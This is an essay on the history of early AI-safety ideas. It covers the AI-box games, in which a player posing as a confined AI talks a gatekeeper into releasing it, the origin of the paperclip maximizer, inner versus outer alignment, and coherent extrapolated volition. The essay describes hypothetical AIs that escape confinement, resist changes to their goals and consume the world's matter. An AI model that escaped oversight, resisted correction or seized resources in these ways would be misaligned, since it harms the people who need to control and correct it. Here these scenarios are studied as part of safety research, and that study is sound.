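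Because the conversations are secret, nobody else can judge whether what moved the two gatekeepers would also move someone with real responsibility. Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy makes sense if his aim was to unsettle overconfident people, but the secrecy makes the games much less useful as evidence. Finney's public interviews would have helped without revealing anything that happened in the games.

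Two wins are also a poor guide to how often the AI would get out, because a player who won only half of such games would still win the first two a quarter of the time.

Each game also tested only one keeper, who alone could release the AI. Byzantine Laser started an undated thread about the games, *The AI Box Experiment*, on the forum of Eclipse Phase, a science-fiction role-playing game. One reply came from Arenamontanus, a name that Sandberg uses online, although nothing in the thread confirms that it was him. The poster thought the results were impressive and, because he knew some of the people involved, found it hard to believe that Yudkowsky had made them up.

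However, Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample. Many real prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet very few get out that way. A prison has checks on decisions and penalties for disloyal guards, and such a system can be much harder to convince than a person. He did not know whether a system like this would work against a superintelligence. He also wanted someone to do the experiment properly and without secrecy, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. If Arenamontanus was Sandberg, one of Bostrom's closest colleagues rated the evidence about as low as Yudkowsky now does on his page.

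Yudkowsky lists a committee of gatekeepers among the possible variants on his page, but says he does not have time to play these variants himself.

### The later games

Yudkowsky's later results are another reason for caution. In 2008 he wrote that he had played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. They seemed to him mainly curious, not sincerely convinced that even a superhuman AI would fail, but the money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. He won the first game and lost the next two, which brought his total to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

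In 2002 a gatekeeper who released the AI gave up a prize of $10 or $20, but in these later games he would have to pay a large sum of his own. The players were different people with different beliefs, so three games cannot show that the money decided the results. Still, the two losses make it harder to assume that a gatekeeper with a lot at stake would behave as Russell and McFadzean did.

The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the third game still supported confining AI where it makes sense afterwards. Losing the game was compatible with that view, since someone may think a gatekeeper can fail and still want an AI to have one, along with other safeguards in case the gatekeeper fails.

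The two losses also do not show that confinement is safe. An AI that could talk its way out only occasionally would still be a serious danger. The older argument is enough to support Bostrom's statement that a superintelligence "might" do so, and he could have left out the sentence about experimental evidence with very little effect on his case.

Yudkowsky never added the three later games to his page, so a reader who follows Bostrom's reference today finds two wins and no losses. In a 2012 paper on AI that only answers questions, Bostrom, Sandberg and their Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong cited the same page to credit Yudkowsky with the experiment, and they thanked him in the acknowledgements. Bostrom discussed confinement again two years later in *Superintelligence*.

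## Who first described the paperclip maximizer, and did both authors mean the same thing?

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom cited Yudkowsky for the AI-box games and for friendliness, but he cited nobody for the superintelligence that makes paperclips. The earliest known mention of such an AI is in a mailing-list post Yudkowsky wrote that March, about four and a half months before Bostrom presented the paper. Bostrom may already have written his version by then, so the dates don't settle who thought of it first. Yudkowsky has since said that, as far as he knows, the example was his, and that its meaning changed as people passed it on.

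### The solar system as a calculator

The idea behind the paperclip maximizer is older than the paperclip example. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), first written in 2001, includes a badly programmed superintelligence among the risks it covers. Bostrom tried to rank the sudden disasters by how likely they were to cause extinction and put this one fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

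In Bostrom's example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. In his view, the AI's makers have mistakenly turned a subgoal into a supergoal. Once solving the problem is an end in itself, the AI has no reason to spare anything it could use for calculating.

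This AI is nearly the paperclip maximizer. It has a harmless-sounding goal and no malice, and it destroys everyone because it can use the matter they are made of. The later paperclip example shows much more clearly that a very intelligent mind could pursue something worthless, because nobody wants a solar system full of paperclips, while a person could sensibly want the answer to a mathematical problem.

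Bostrom refers readers to "Friendly AI 0.9" "for further analysis" of the calculating device. This was an early version of *Creating Friendly AI* that Yudkowsky had put online in 2001. Version 1.0 has a section on this kind of failure, which Yudkowsky calls "subgoal stomp". The Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety, summarises the scenario in its entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*. People ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved, and it turns the solar system into "computronium", or matter arranged for computing.

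The entry adds that the idea may have come, in slightly different words, from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. If so, neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was the first to imagine an AI that uses up the world for a trivial task. Both were writing about such an AI by 2001, though, and Bostrom had read Yudkowsky on the subject.

### The texts of 2003 and 2004

Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips in a post to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He wrote that a certain class of hostile AIs would disturb him less if he thought they would have any of the qualities under discussion other than "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips".

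In the same thread he gave AIXI-tl as an example of a system that could be superhumanly effective, permanently hostile and not sentient. AIXI-tl is a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, within set limits on computing time and program length.

Yudkowsky mentioned the paperclips in passing and did not say where they came from. His readers may have already known the example, but they did not need to, since anyone can see that making endless paperclips is pointless.

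Bostrom presented his paper that summer at InterSymp 2003, a conference on systems research and cybernetics held in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August. The Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, has a copy of his homepage from 29 July that does not list the paper and one from 5 August that does, so he probably put it online late in the conference or just after it. The archived copies of the paper from August 2003, December 2003 and April 2004 are identical, so if he revised the web version, he did so before the first of these or after the last.

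Bostrom mentions paperclips twice. The first time, he warns readers not to expect an AI to have human motives. He writes that a superintelligence might have serving humanity as its supergoal and feel no desire to rebel. It might instead have a single "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal.

Bostrom returns to the example when he discusses what could go wrong. A well-meaning team might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system" and produce a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It would turn the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. He then describes a subtler danger, a world that people would now call desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. He concludes that we should be careful what we wish for from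 a superintelligence, "because we might get it".

On 18 September, about six weeks after the paper went online, Bostrom was the guest on SL4's chat channel, so members who had not read his paper had a good chance to hear about it. Two weeks later Yudkowsky sent SL4 a joke for players of role-playing games, *HUMOR: Friendly AI Critical Failure Table* (Yudkowsky, 2003). A player whose attempt to build a Friendly AI goes badly wrong rolls three ten-sided dice and looks up the total to see what happens to the world. In one result the AI explodes, and in another people must post their wishes to a box in Minnesota with a $25 fee.

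None of the results involves paperclips. Yudkowsky would have had an obvious place to use the paperclip AI if it had already been a standing joke on the list. This is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because he may have preferred new jokes, and he had certainly thought of paperclips by then.

By early 2004 Yudkowsky was using the example at greater length. In February he and Keith Henson, another member of SL4, discussed whether an AI spread over enormous distances would come into conflict with itself. Yudkowsky had argued that it need not. "The target is constant," he wrote, "only the aim gets updated." An AI could learn everything it needed to turn all it saw into paperclips, and its distant parts would not disagree, because they would all have the goal of making paperclips.

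Henson objected that such an AI might start to think about what paperclips are for. It might switch from metal to plastic, decide that report covers work better, and end up making magnetic storage so that nobody needed to clip paper at all. On 15 February Yudkowsky replied by asking why any of that would matter to a mind that wanted only paperclips. Henson was treating paperclips as a means of holding paper together, but for this AI they would be the supergoal, with no further purpose behind them. Yudkowsky added that people who want something else should not build "a paperclip optimization process".

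Neither man uses the phrase "paperclip maximizer" in any of these passages. Yudkowsky's "paperclip optimization process" comes closest.

### What Yudkowsky remembered

Fifteen years after the first of these texts, the writer and podcast host Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky whether the thought experiment had originated with Bostrom. Yudkowsky replied, "As far as I know, it's me," then added, "It could still be Bostrom," according to MIRI's transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018).

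Yudkowsky relied on someone else's search of the archives of the mailing list where the example seemed likely to have started. He had asked this person who first thought of it. Yudkowsky said that if it did start there, he was the first to say "paperclips". His claim was therefore about the word, and he did not rule out that he or Bostrom had first used it somewhere else.

Yudkowsky recalled that he was answering somebody who had argued that humans had no right to constrain minds smarter than themselves, and that such minds would surely create something worthwhile even if nobody could predict what. He sympathised with the feeling but thought it rested on a factual mistake about what a powerful AI would do. He replied that he was worried about an AI with a "randomly rolled utility function". A utility function gives every outcome a score, and an agent with one tries to bring about the outcome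 with the highest score. This AI's utility function would happen to give the highest score to "a particular kind of tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip".

In December 2018 he gave much the same description in a tweet, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, which he thought he had probably sent to the Extropians list or SL4. He remembered writing about losing control of an AI's utility function, so that the most efficient way to satisfy it was to make tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody seems to have announced finding the message.

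Yudkowsky's post of March 2003 matches part of this memory. In discussing whether hostile AIs would have certain qualities, he said they would have nothing but intelligence and a pointless goal. That would be a natural reply to someone who expected any superior mind to be worth having. But the sentence about paperclips doesn't mention molecules or a loss of control. Either there was an earlier message, or Yudkowsky later combined the 2003 post in his memory with an explanation he worked out afterward. People easily do this with remarks they have repeated for years, and this one was at least 15 years old when he tried to recall it.

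### Did one of them get it from the other?

Even if both dates were exact, the order in which the two texts appeared would be weak evidence of who described the paperclip maximizer first. A mailing-list post reaches its readers within minutes, but speakers at a July conference have usually submitted their papers some months earlier, so Bostrom could have written about paperclips before anyone read Yudkowsky's post. His reference list dates *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, which suggests that he was still working on at least that part of the paper that year, but it does not show whether he wrote the passages about paperclips before or after 11 March.

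Yudkowsky has the better claim to have described the paperclip maximizer first, because his description is the earliest that survives. He sent it to a mailing list that Bostrom had belonged to for years, so Bostrom could have seen the post and used the example. A passing remark in an email would have been easy to forget or to think not worth citing.

The claim that nothing earlier exists is less certain. A LessWrong user had the AI model Claude search both lists, including the 21,302 messages on SL4, and it found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. But it also reported that SL4 first discussed them in June 2004. It therefore missed Yudkowsky's exchange with Henson four months earlier, and could have missed other messages too. The surviving Extropians archive is also incomplete, and no archive covers private emails or conversations.

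Bostrom's habit of citing Yudkowsky counts somewhat in his favour. When he wrote about the calculating device in 2001, he referred readers to Yudkowsky. If he had known that the paperclips also came from Yudkowsky, he would probably have added a third note to him in the 2003 paper. He therefore probably believed that the example was his own or nobody's in particular, though he could have been wrong. He had also been thinking about the general problem for at least two years, and to arrive at the paperclips he needed only to replace the goal of solving a mathematical problem with a more obviously worthless one.

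If Bostrom did think of it first, though, Yudkowsky must have heard of it before the paper was online. He could have seen a draft, or Bostrom could have mentioned it in conversation or in a message that has since disappeared. No document supports any of these possibilities.

Perhaps both authors took the idea from the same conversation, or from a joke already going round. That would explain why they mention it so casually within a few months of each other and why neither credits anyone. It would also fit Yudkowsky's doubts in 2018, since people who talk an idea over often can't remember who contributed which part. But a lost conversation could explain almost any pattern of evidence, so the fit here is only weak support for this explanation.

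The two authors more likely had some contact over the idea, direct or indirect, than came up with it completely independently. They were acquaintances who had read each other's work for years, and in the same year both chose paperclips for an AI with a worthless goal. They may still have done so separately, since a writer who wants an example of a cheap, dull object may well have a paperclip on the desk, though staples, buttons or drawing pins would have done just as well.

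Even if the two men meant different things by the example, that would be weak evidence that they thought of it independently, since people often borrow an example to make a new point. It is also doubtful that they meant different things in 2003.

Bostrom does not seem to have said publicly where he got the paperclip example. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a press article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says he created the thought experiment, but those are the journalist's words.

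Yudkowsky made the first known mention of an AI that wants only paperclips. Bostrom gave the first known account of how such an AI might come about and what it would do to the earth, and he put the idea into an academic publication. One of them probably influenced the other. It isn't certain who invented the idea, though the dates slightly favour Yudkowsky.

### A wrong instruction or a goal nobody chose

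Today people usually argue about what the paperclip maximizer means in terms of outer and inner alignment. Neither man had these terms in 2003, since they came into use around 2019, as researchers tried to describe what can go wrong when an AI gets its goals from training.

A company might train an AI to keep its warehouse tidy and score it by how few objects are on the floor. If the AI burns the stock to raise its score, that is an outer alignment failure, because the company chose the wrong score. An inner alignment failure can happen even when the score really does measure tidiness. If the tidy floors in training all happen to be white, the AI may learn the goal of making surfaces white instead. It would do well in the warehouse, but start painting other surfaces white once it was free to act outside.

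A better statement of what people want could prevent the first failure but not the second, in which the AI never adopted the stated goal. Someone who hears about an AI that destroys the world because its owner asked for paperclips may conclude that people should simply avoid asking for silly things. If Yudkowsky is right, that advice doesn't address most of the danger.

This is why he objects to the popular version, in which somebody builds a paperclip factory and the AI in charge of it takes over the universe. In the interview that MIRI transcribed, he says the first highly capable general AI will come from a laboratory that set out to build one, just as the first aeroplane did not assemble itself in a junkyard. He adds that the people in such a laboratory will not be stupid enough to tell it to make paperclips. He compares the popular version to a Hollywood film, whose writers need somebody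 to do something foolish.

His real worry was that it is technically hard to give an AI a particular goal and get it to keep that goal and carry it out in the world. If this fails, the AI will do something else that looks random to us. Paperclips stand for anything that would be worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies who was ready to value things humans do not yet understand.

The tiny molecules come from an argument about efficiency. In his December 2018 tweet, Yudkowsky described them as what gives the AI the most utility "per gram". Suppose the AI's goal gives it one point for every object of a certain shape, whatever its size. A steel paperclip weighs about a gram and contains roughly 10²² atoms. If a thousand atoms are enough to make the shape, the same steel yields about 10¹⁹ objects, which earn ten billion billion points instead of one. An AI that only maximizes points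 would therefore make the objects as small as it could.

### Do the early texts support his account?

The March 2003 post does not say how the AI came to be devoted to paperclips. The cause could be a foolish instruction, a design error or a goal that emerged by accident. AIXI-tl, his example in the same thread, is closer to the outer kind of failure. It is designed to pursue only reward, which makes it dangerous because it might do terrible things to get it.

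The February 2004 exchange supports Yudkowsky even less. Henson was plainly thinking of ordinary office paperclips, since he talked about metal, plastic and sheets of paper. If Yudkowsky had always meant molecular shapes, this was a natural moment to say so, but he accepted Henson's picture and asked what it mattered "so long as there are paperclips". His advice not to build a paperclip optimizer also suggests he assumed the builder could choose the AI's goal.

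The same exchange does touch on how learning might change an AI's goals. Yudkowsky guessed that Henson had in mind a method such as training neural networks by reinforcement, which does not clearly separate what an AI knows from what it values. Inner alignment failures are a worry for such systems, but Yudkowsky was contrasting these systems with his paperclip AI, which could learn any amount without its goal changing. In 2004 he used paperclips to illustrate a fixed goal, and he left open where that goal came from.

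The best early support for Yudkowsky's account is probably the joke table, in which players fail to build a Friendly AI and roll dice to see what they get instead. In one result, the AI fixes on a strange subculture and spreads it across all of human space. In another, the project produces a perfect girlfriend or boyfriend instead of the intended AI. These results are very close to a mind with a "randomly rolled" goal. But Yudkowsky also included failures of the other kind, such as an AI that grants every spoken request literally. The table shows that by October 2003 he had thought about AIs that end up with goals nobody meant to give them, but it does not connect them with paperclips.

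His later account may well describe what he had in mind, but no known text from those years confirms it. A few casual posts can't be expected to give a full explanation, but readers who took the paperclips literally were not misrepresenting anything he is known to have published by then.

Bostrom's paper does not contain the story that Yudkowsky complains about either. There is no factory at the start, and nobody asks for paperclips. The superintelligence builds the paperclip plants once it has the goal. Bostrom's programmers mean well, so they would be unlikely to choose paperclips as its supreme goal. They make a mistake in designing the goal system, but Bostrom does not say what the mistake is.

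Bostrom's example is still closer to an outer failure than to an inner one, because people make the mistake when they design the goals, and the superintelligence then does exactly what its goal system requires. He makes the same point when he warns about getting what we wish for. In an earlier paper, he had also worried about an AI that would carry out "the faulty goals it has erroneously been given".

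But the distinction does not apply very well to the AI that Bostrom was imagining. Both he and Yudkowsky wanted an AI with an explicit top goal. If the goal is written down inside the machine, the AI's goal is less likely to differ from the one people specified. That difference became a central worry once researchers were training large neural networks and could not simply read the networks' goals.

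In 2003 Yudkowsky and Bostrom made much the same point, that great intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky used paperclips to deny that a powerful AI must have qualities people would admire, and Bostrom first used them to deny that it must have human motives. Bostrom later named their shared point the orthogonality thesis, which is roughly the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal.

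Yudkowsky uses paperclips again to argue that an intelligent AI could have such a goal. Suppose a powerful visitor from another dimension offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it made. People would work out how to make an enormous number. They would still grow food and do research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips. So making paperclips very well is not unintelligent, and an AI that wanted them for their own sake could do everything that civilisation does.

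The argument shows that an AI could pursue a pointless task competently without any defect in its reasoning. It does not show how likely anyone is to build such an AI. That depends partly on whether the danger lies in a careless designer or in a process that produces unintended goals even for careful ones. Yudkowsky has a reservation about the name, because making a human more intelligent may well change that person's values. He thinks a paperclip maximizer's values would stay the same.

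### From paperclips to squiggles

The disputes over who first described the paperclip maximizer and what it meant both appear in the LessWrong community's own reference entry. The older version, *Paperclip maximizer*, says that Bostrom first described the idea in 2003. It explains that paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build an AI to maximize them and because they stir up little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

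The credit later changed twice, according to the revision history of the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. The first change attributed the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003. The second credited Yudkowsky with first mentioning it on the Extropians list and removed Bostrom's name from the sentence. Judging by the order of the revisions, Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, had made both changes by 5 April 2023.

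The first of these edits also renamed the entry "squiggle maximizer", meaning an AI that fills the universe with molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. The new name is meant to stop readers from thinking of office supplies. According to a historical note, many people thought the old name referred to an AI that someone had instructed to make paperclips, so they took the example to illustrate an outer alignment failure instead of the intended inner alignment failure.

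The note had stated as fact that the original lesson was about inner alignment. Arnold's next edit rightly changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it, because the claim rests on what Yudkowsky said many years later. The new sentence about who came first needed similar care. In the surviving texts, Yudkowsky is the first to mention paperclips, in 2003. The entry now says he was the first to mention a squiggle maximizer, but no one has found a text from that time in which he did.

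There is a good case for a separate name for an AI that ends up with a goal nobody chose. It is harder to justify applying that name retroactively to the older example, which was already circulating independently and which Bostrom had published in a different form. Yudkowsky did not always define the example by how the AI got its goal either. *Paperclip maximizer*, an undated reference entry by Yudkowsky and others, describes an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips and to how many seconds each one lasts, so sixty paperclips that last a minute are worth as much to it as one that lasts an hour. That definition would fit the AI whether or not its makers had intended it to have this goal.

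The renaming also left much of the old text in place. The April 2023 version of LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* still explains that the AI would improve its own intelligence to make more paperclips. It also still uses Bostrom's 2003 words to describe what would happen next, with the earth and then space turning into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

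## Where did coherent extrapolated volition come from, and what did Bostrom do with it?

Between his two mentions of paperclips in the 2003 paper, Bostrom suggests, without a citation, that people could ask a superintelligence for help with questions of value. If people were unsure how to judge some possible outcomes, it could estimate how they would judge those outcomes if they had thought long and carefully and had better memories and more intelligence.

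The following spring, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed building an AI around an estimate of that kind. Bostrom's superintelligence gives advice on particular questions, but its designers still have to choose its top goal. In Yudkowsky's proposal, that goal is to do what people would want under better conditions. Hibbard was still calling this "collective volition" in December 2005, so that seems to have been Yudkowsky's original name for it.

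### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is to have box B, since he asked for A only because he thought it held the diamond. Someone who knew where the diamond was and gave him box A would be doing what he asked without really helping him.

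To work out what Fred would choose here, the helper has to correct only one of his beliefs. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and by then he might have given up many of his people's beliefs. His answer might also depend on how those years went. But some of his wishes are already clear. He would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

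Yudkowsky calls a procedure for working out someone's volition a "dynamic". He uses three rough measures to describe its results:

- Spread is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict, his volition has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he didn't get one.
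- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need a lot of education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thought that people should usually make only short-distance guesses on each other's behalf, because they guess badly and are too ready to interfere in others' lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. But he thought a machine that could grant any wish needed different precautions. He saw little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that would warn him about a fatal wish and then grant it anyway.

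### What the definition means

Yudkowsky defines CEV in a single long sentence, which he describes as poetic, and then explains it phrase by phrase:

- "Knew more": Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- "Thought faster": Someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would prefer a plan that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also includes being smarter here.
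- "Were more the people we wished we were": Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition.
- "Had grown up farther together": The AI should not imagine each person developing alone in a padded cell. It should allow for the ways people influence each other, including those that make them kinder.
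- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": If the future depends on decisions that humanity has not made yet, the AI should leave the options open.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": The AI should act on wishes that many people clearly share and few people strongly oppose.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": The AI should count only those desires that people would want it to count.
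- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": The process can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

Coherence depends on how strong and how clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky writes that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but invented numbers can illustrate the idea. Suppose 60% of people want some change with a strength of 1, and muddle halves the weight of their wish. Another 10% oppose the change with a strength of 5 and no muddle. The support comes to 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30 and the opposition to 10 × 5 = 50, so the AI leaves things as they are.

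If the 10% wanted the change and the 60% opposed it, the same numbers would favour the change by 50 to 30. That might still not be enough, because Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to block an action than to authorise one. An AI that prevents one outcome closes off far less of the future than an AI that steers everyone toward a single outcome.

He also trusted distant extrapolations more as warnings than as instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would care enormously about cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. Yudkowsky thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should consult a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

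Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky partly withdrew them. He realised he had confused a world people might like to live in with a process for finding out what world they would like. He wanted CEV to be an "initial dynamic", which would run first and could then replace itself with anything humanity preferred. If every large change needed broad agreement, people might never be able to replace the programmers' first attempt. He now wanted the cautious rules in the initial dynamic only if they did not make it too hard to replace. He left the old rules in the document and put the correction after them, so they are easy to quote without it.

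### Why include everyone?

Yudkowsky thought that the programmers of such an AI had no right to more say than anyone else. To test this, he imagined al-Qaeda terrorists building a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. They would reject his advice to give up their religion, just as he would reject their advice to put the Qur'an into practice. But each side could advise the other not to rely on its present beliefs, to ask what it would think if it knew more, and to include the whole world, and Yudkowsky decided to follow that advice himself.

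Yudkowsky admitted that the result could be terrible. If 80% of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might approve a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since this would not harm the voters themselves. One questioner, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable that basic rights would depend on such a vote. Yudkowsky refused to write a list of rights into the initial dynamic, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone. He thought if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

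Yudkowsky's main protection was a possible "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After a no, the programmers could try another version, but he thought they should stop after three. Choosing among three versions would give them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. However, the judge might reject a good outcome. Yudkowsky was sure that something about even a very good future would horrify people today, much as the year 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800.

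### Who had the thought before 2004?

Philosophers had long tried to explain what is good or right by asking what people would want or approve of if they were better informed. In 1952 Roderick Firth analysed moral judgements in terms of the reactions of an ideal observer, who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial and consistent. In 1979 Richard Brandt counted a person's own desires as rational if they would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

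Peter Railton's 1986 version is closest to the story of Fred. Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, and Railton thinks this is what makes them good for him.

John Rawls had a related idea, "reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Yudkowsky's phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" describes a similar adjustment, because people's wishes help determine which of those wishes should count.

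Yudkowsky mentions none of these philosophers in 2004. He credits a science fiction novel, Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, with starting him thinking about this kind of Friendliness. Two of the Singularity Institute's writers, Muehlhauser and Helm, later made the philosophical connection in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), which places CEV in a family of theories that includes Brandt's and Railton's. Yudkowsky's contribution was to turn a theory of what is good into a goal for a machine, so he also had to say how to combine billions of people's wishes and what the machine should do when it couldn't predict them.

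Yudkowsky had begun this work before Bostrom's paper appeared. In *Creating Friendly AI*, which Bostrom cites for friendliness, he says that when an AI's goals leave a question open, it should decide as its programmers would, or as "a normative human" (roughly, a person who reasons as people ought to) would ask it to. He also compares humanity's combined altruism to a laser beam. He uses the image again in 2004 to explain why wishes might cohere, arguing that the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because such people love everyone.

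*Re: QUES: CFAI*, a message to SL4 apparently written by Yudkowsky, probably in June 2002, sums up the core of Friendliness in one instruction: "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built." So he was already asking the AI to follow an idealised human judgement, although in these passages he idealises the programmer more than the public.

Bostrom could have found the general idea in *Creating Friendly AI*, but he did not need to. He was a trained philosopher, and Railton and others had already published similar suggestions. His mention of longer thought and better intelligence is closer to the 2004 definition of CEV than these earlier passages by Yudkowsky are, so Yudkowsky may have taken something from him. But Yudkowsky's own texts of 2001 and 2002 already led toward CEV. The idea was common enough that neither man clearly owed the other a citation for it.

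### How Bostrom used CEV in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He supposes that people can give a superintelligence any goal they like, and asks which they should choose. He doubts that they could safely write down the answer, because most professional philosophers must be wrong about ethics. In a survey, 25.9% of them favoured ethics based on duties, 23.6% ethics based on consequences and 18.2% ethics based on virtues.

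Even the right theory would leave many details open. If only pleasure matters, for instance, people would still have to decide whether two identical copies of a brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one.

Bostrom's alternative is "indirect normativity", in which people specify a condition that the right values must meet and leave the superintelligence to find those values. He bases this on a "principle of epistemic deference", which holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so we should defer to them where we can. CEV is his first example and, he says, the main prototype. He names Yudkowsky in the text, quotes the whole definition and cites the 2004 document. He does not mention his own 2003 suggestion when discussing CEV, so he gives Yudkowsky more credit than he had to.

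He also supplies the philosophical background that Yudkowsky had left out. He compares CEV with ideal observer theories, and in a note he mentions Railton, Rawls, David Lewis and Henry Sidgwick, among others. But he points out that one could use CEV without treating it as a theory of morality, either as a practical way of approximating what is valuable or for reasons unrelated to ethics.

Yudkowsky gave seven arguments for CEV. Bostrom treats three of them as versions of one point, that any explicit list of rules is likely to have consequences nobody intended. He keeps the other four separate: CEV allows for moral progress, stops a few programmers from deciding everyone's future, gives people less reason to fight over the first superintelligence, and leaves humanity in charge of its own destiny.

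In the argument about fighting, Bostrom replaces Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda programmers with a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist. Neither would be happy with a compromise such as educating girls only up to ninth grade. Both might accept CEV, because each expects everyone to come round to their own view after learning more and thinking more clearly. The al-Qaeda programmers had reasoned the same way about Islam. Bostrom adds in a note that the argument may fail with believers who think even ideal reasoning cannot replace faith.

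Bostrom also answers the objection that such an AI would have nothing to guide it at first, because it would not yet know what an idealised humanity would want. He replies that it could start from safe guesses, such as that people would more probably wish for future generations to live rich and happy lives than for everyone to sit in pain on stools in a dark room. The AI could improve these guesses by studying human culture and brains. The guesses would also limit its methods, so if it thought people would condemn simulations full of suffering, it would avoid running them needlessly.

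This helps with a problem that Yudkowsky left open in 2004, when he told questioners to ask him again in a year. To predict people's wishes, an AI might have to simulate those people in such detail that the simulations would be people too. Bostrom gives the AI a reason to avoid that, but he does not show that it could predict their wishes well enough without doing it.

Bostrom is more worried than Yudkowsky about whose wishes the AI starts from. Both consider starting with the people alive at the time and letting the result decide whether to include others. But Bostrom notices that if the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority could stop it from protecting animals or conscious computer programs simply by withholding consent. Yudkowsky had worried instead about a selfish majority passing a cruel rule.

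Bostrom's objection depends on the cautious rules that Yudkowsky partly withdrew. He quotes one of them, that the AI should "listen carefully for 'no'", without mentioning the correction that follows it. That correction would weaken the objection but not remove it, because Yudkowsky never said how much agreement the revised process would need.

### Should an AI do what is right instead?

Bostrom's largest addition is a comparison between CEV and the goal of doing whatever is morally right, which he calls "moral rightness". An AI with this goal would use its greater intelligence to find out what morality requires. If it concluded that there were no moral truths of the necessary kind, it could switch to CEV or shut down.

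This goal would spare designers several choices that CEV requires, such as whose wishes to include and how much agreement to demand. It would also protect against the possibility that humanity would still want something morally odious after the extra thought. Philosophers disagree about what "morally right" means, but Bostrom doubts that this counts much against the proposal, because CEV's own phrases, such as "grown up farther together", are hard to define too. An AI that understood human language well enough might be able to work out what either means.

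Bostrom's main worry is that what is morally right might be very bad for us. He therefore considers a weaker goal, "moral permissibility", under which the AI would do what humanity's CEV preferred as long as the action was morally permissible. If morality consists of a few basic constraints, this leaves plenty of room for human wishes. But if the only permissible action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might turn the whole accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die.

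Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and let the AI convert the rest into hedonium. Since the rest is about a hundred billion galaxies, keeping one would reduce the total pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion. He accepts that anyone who prefers this does not put moral permissibility above everything else.

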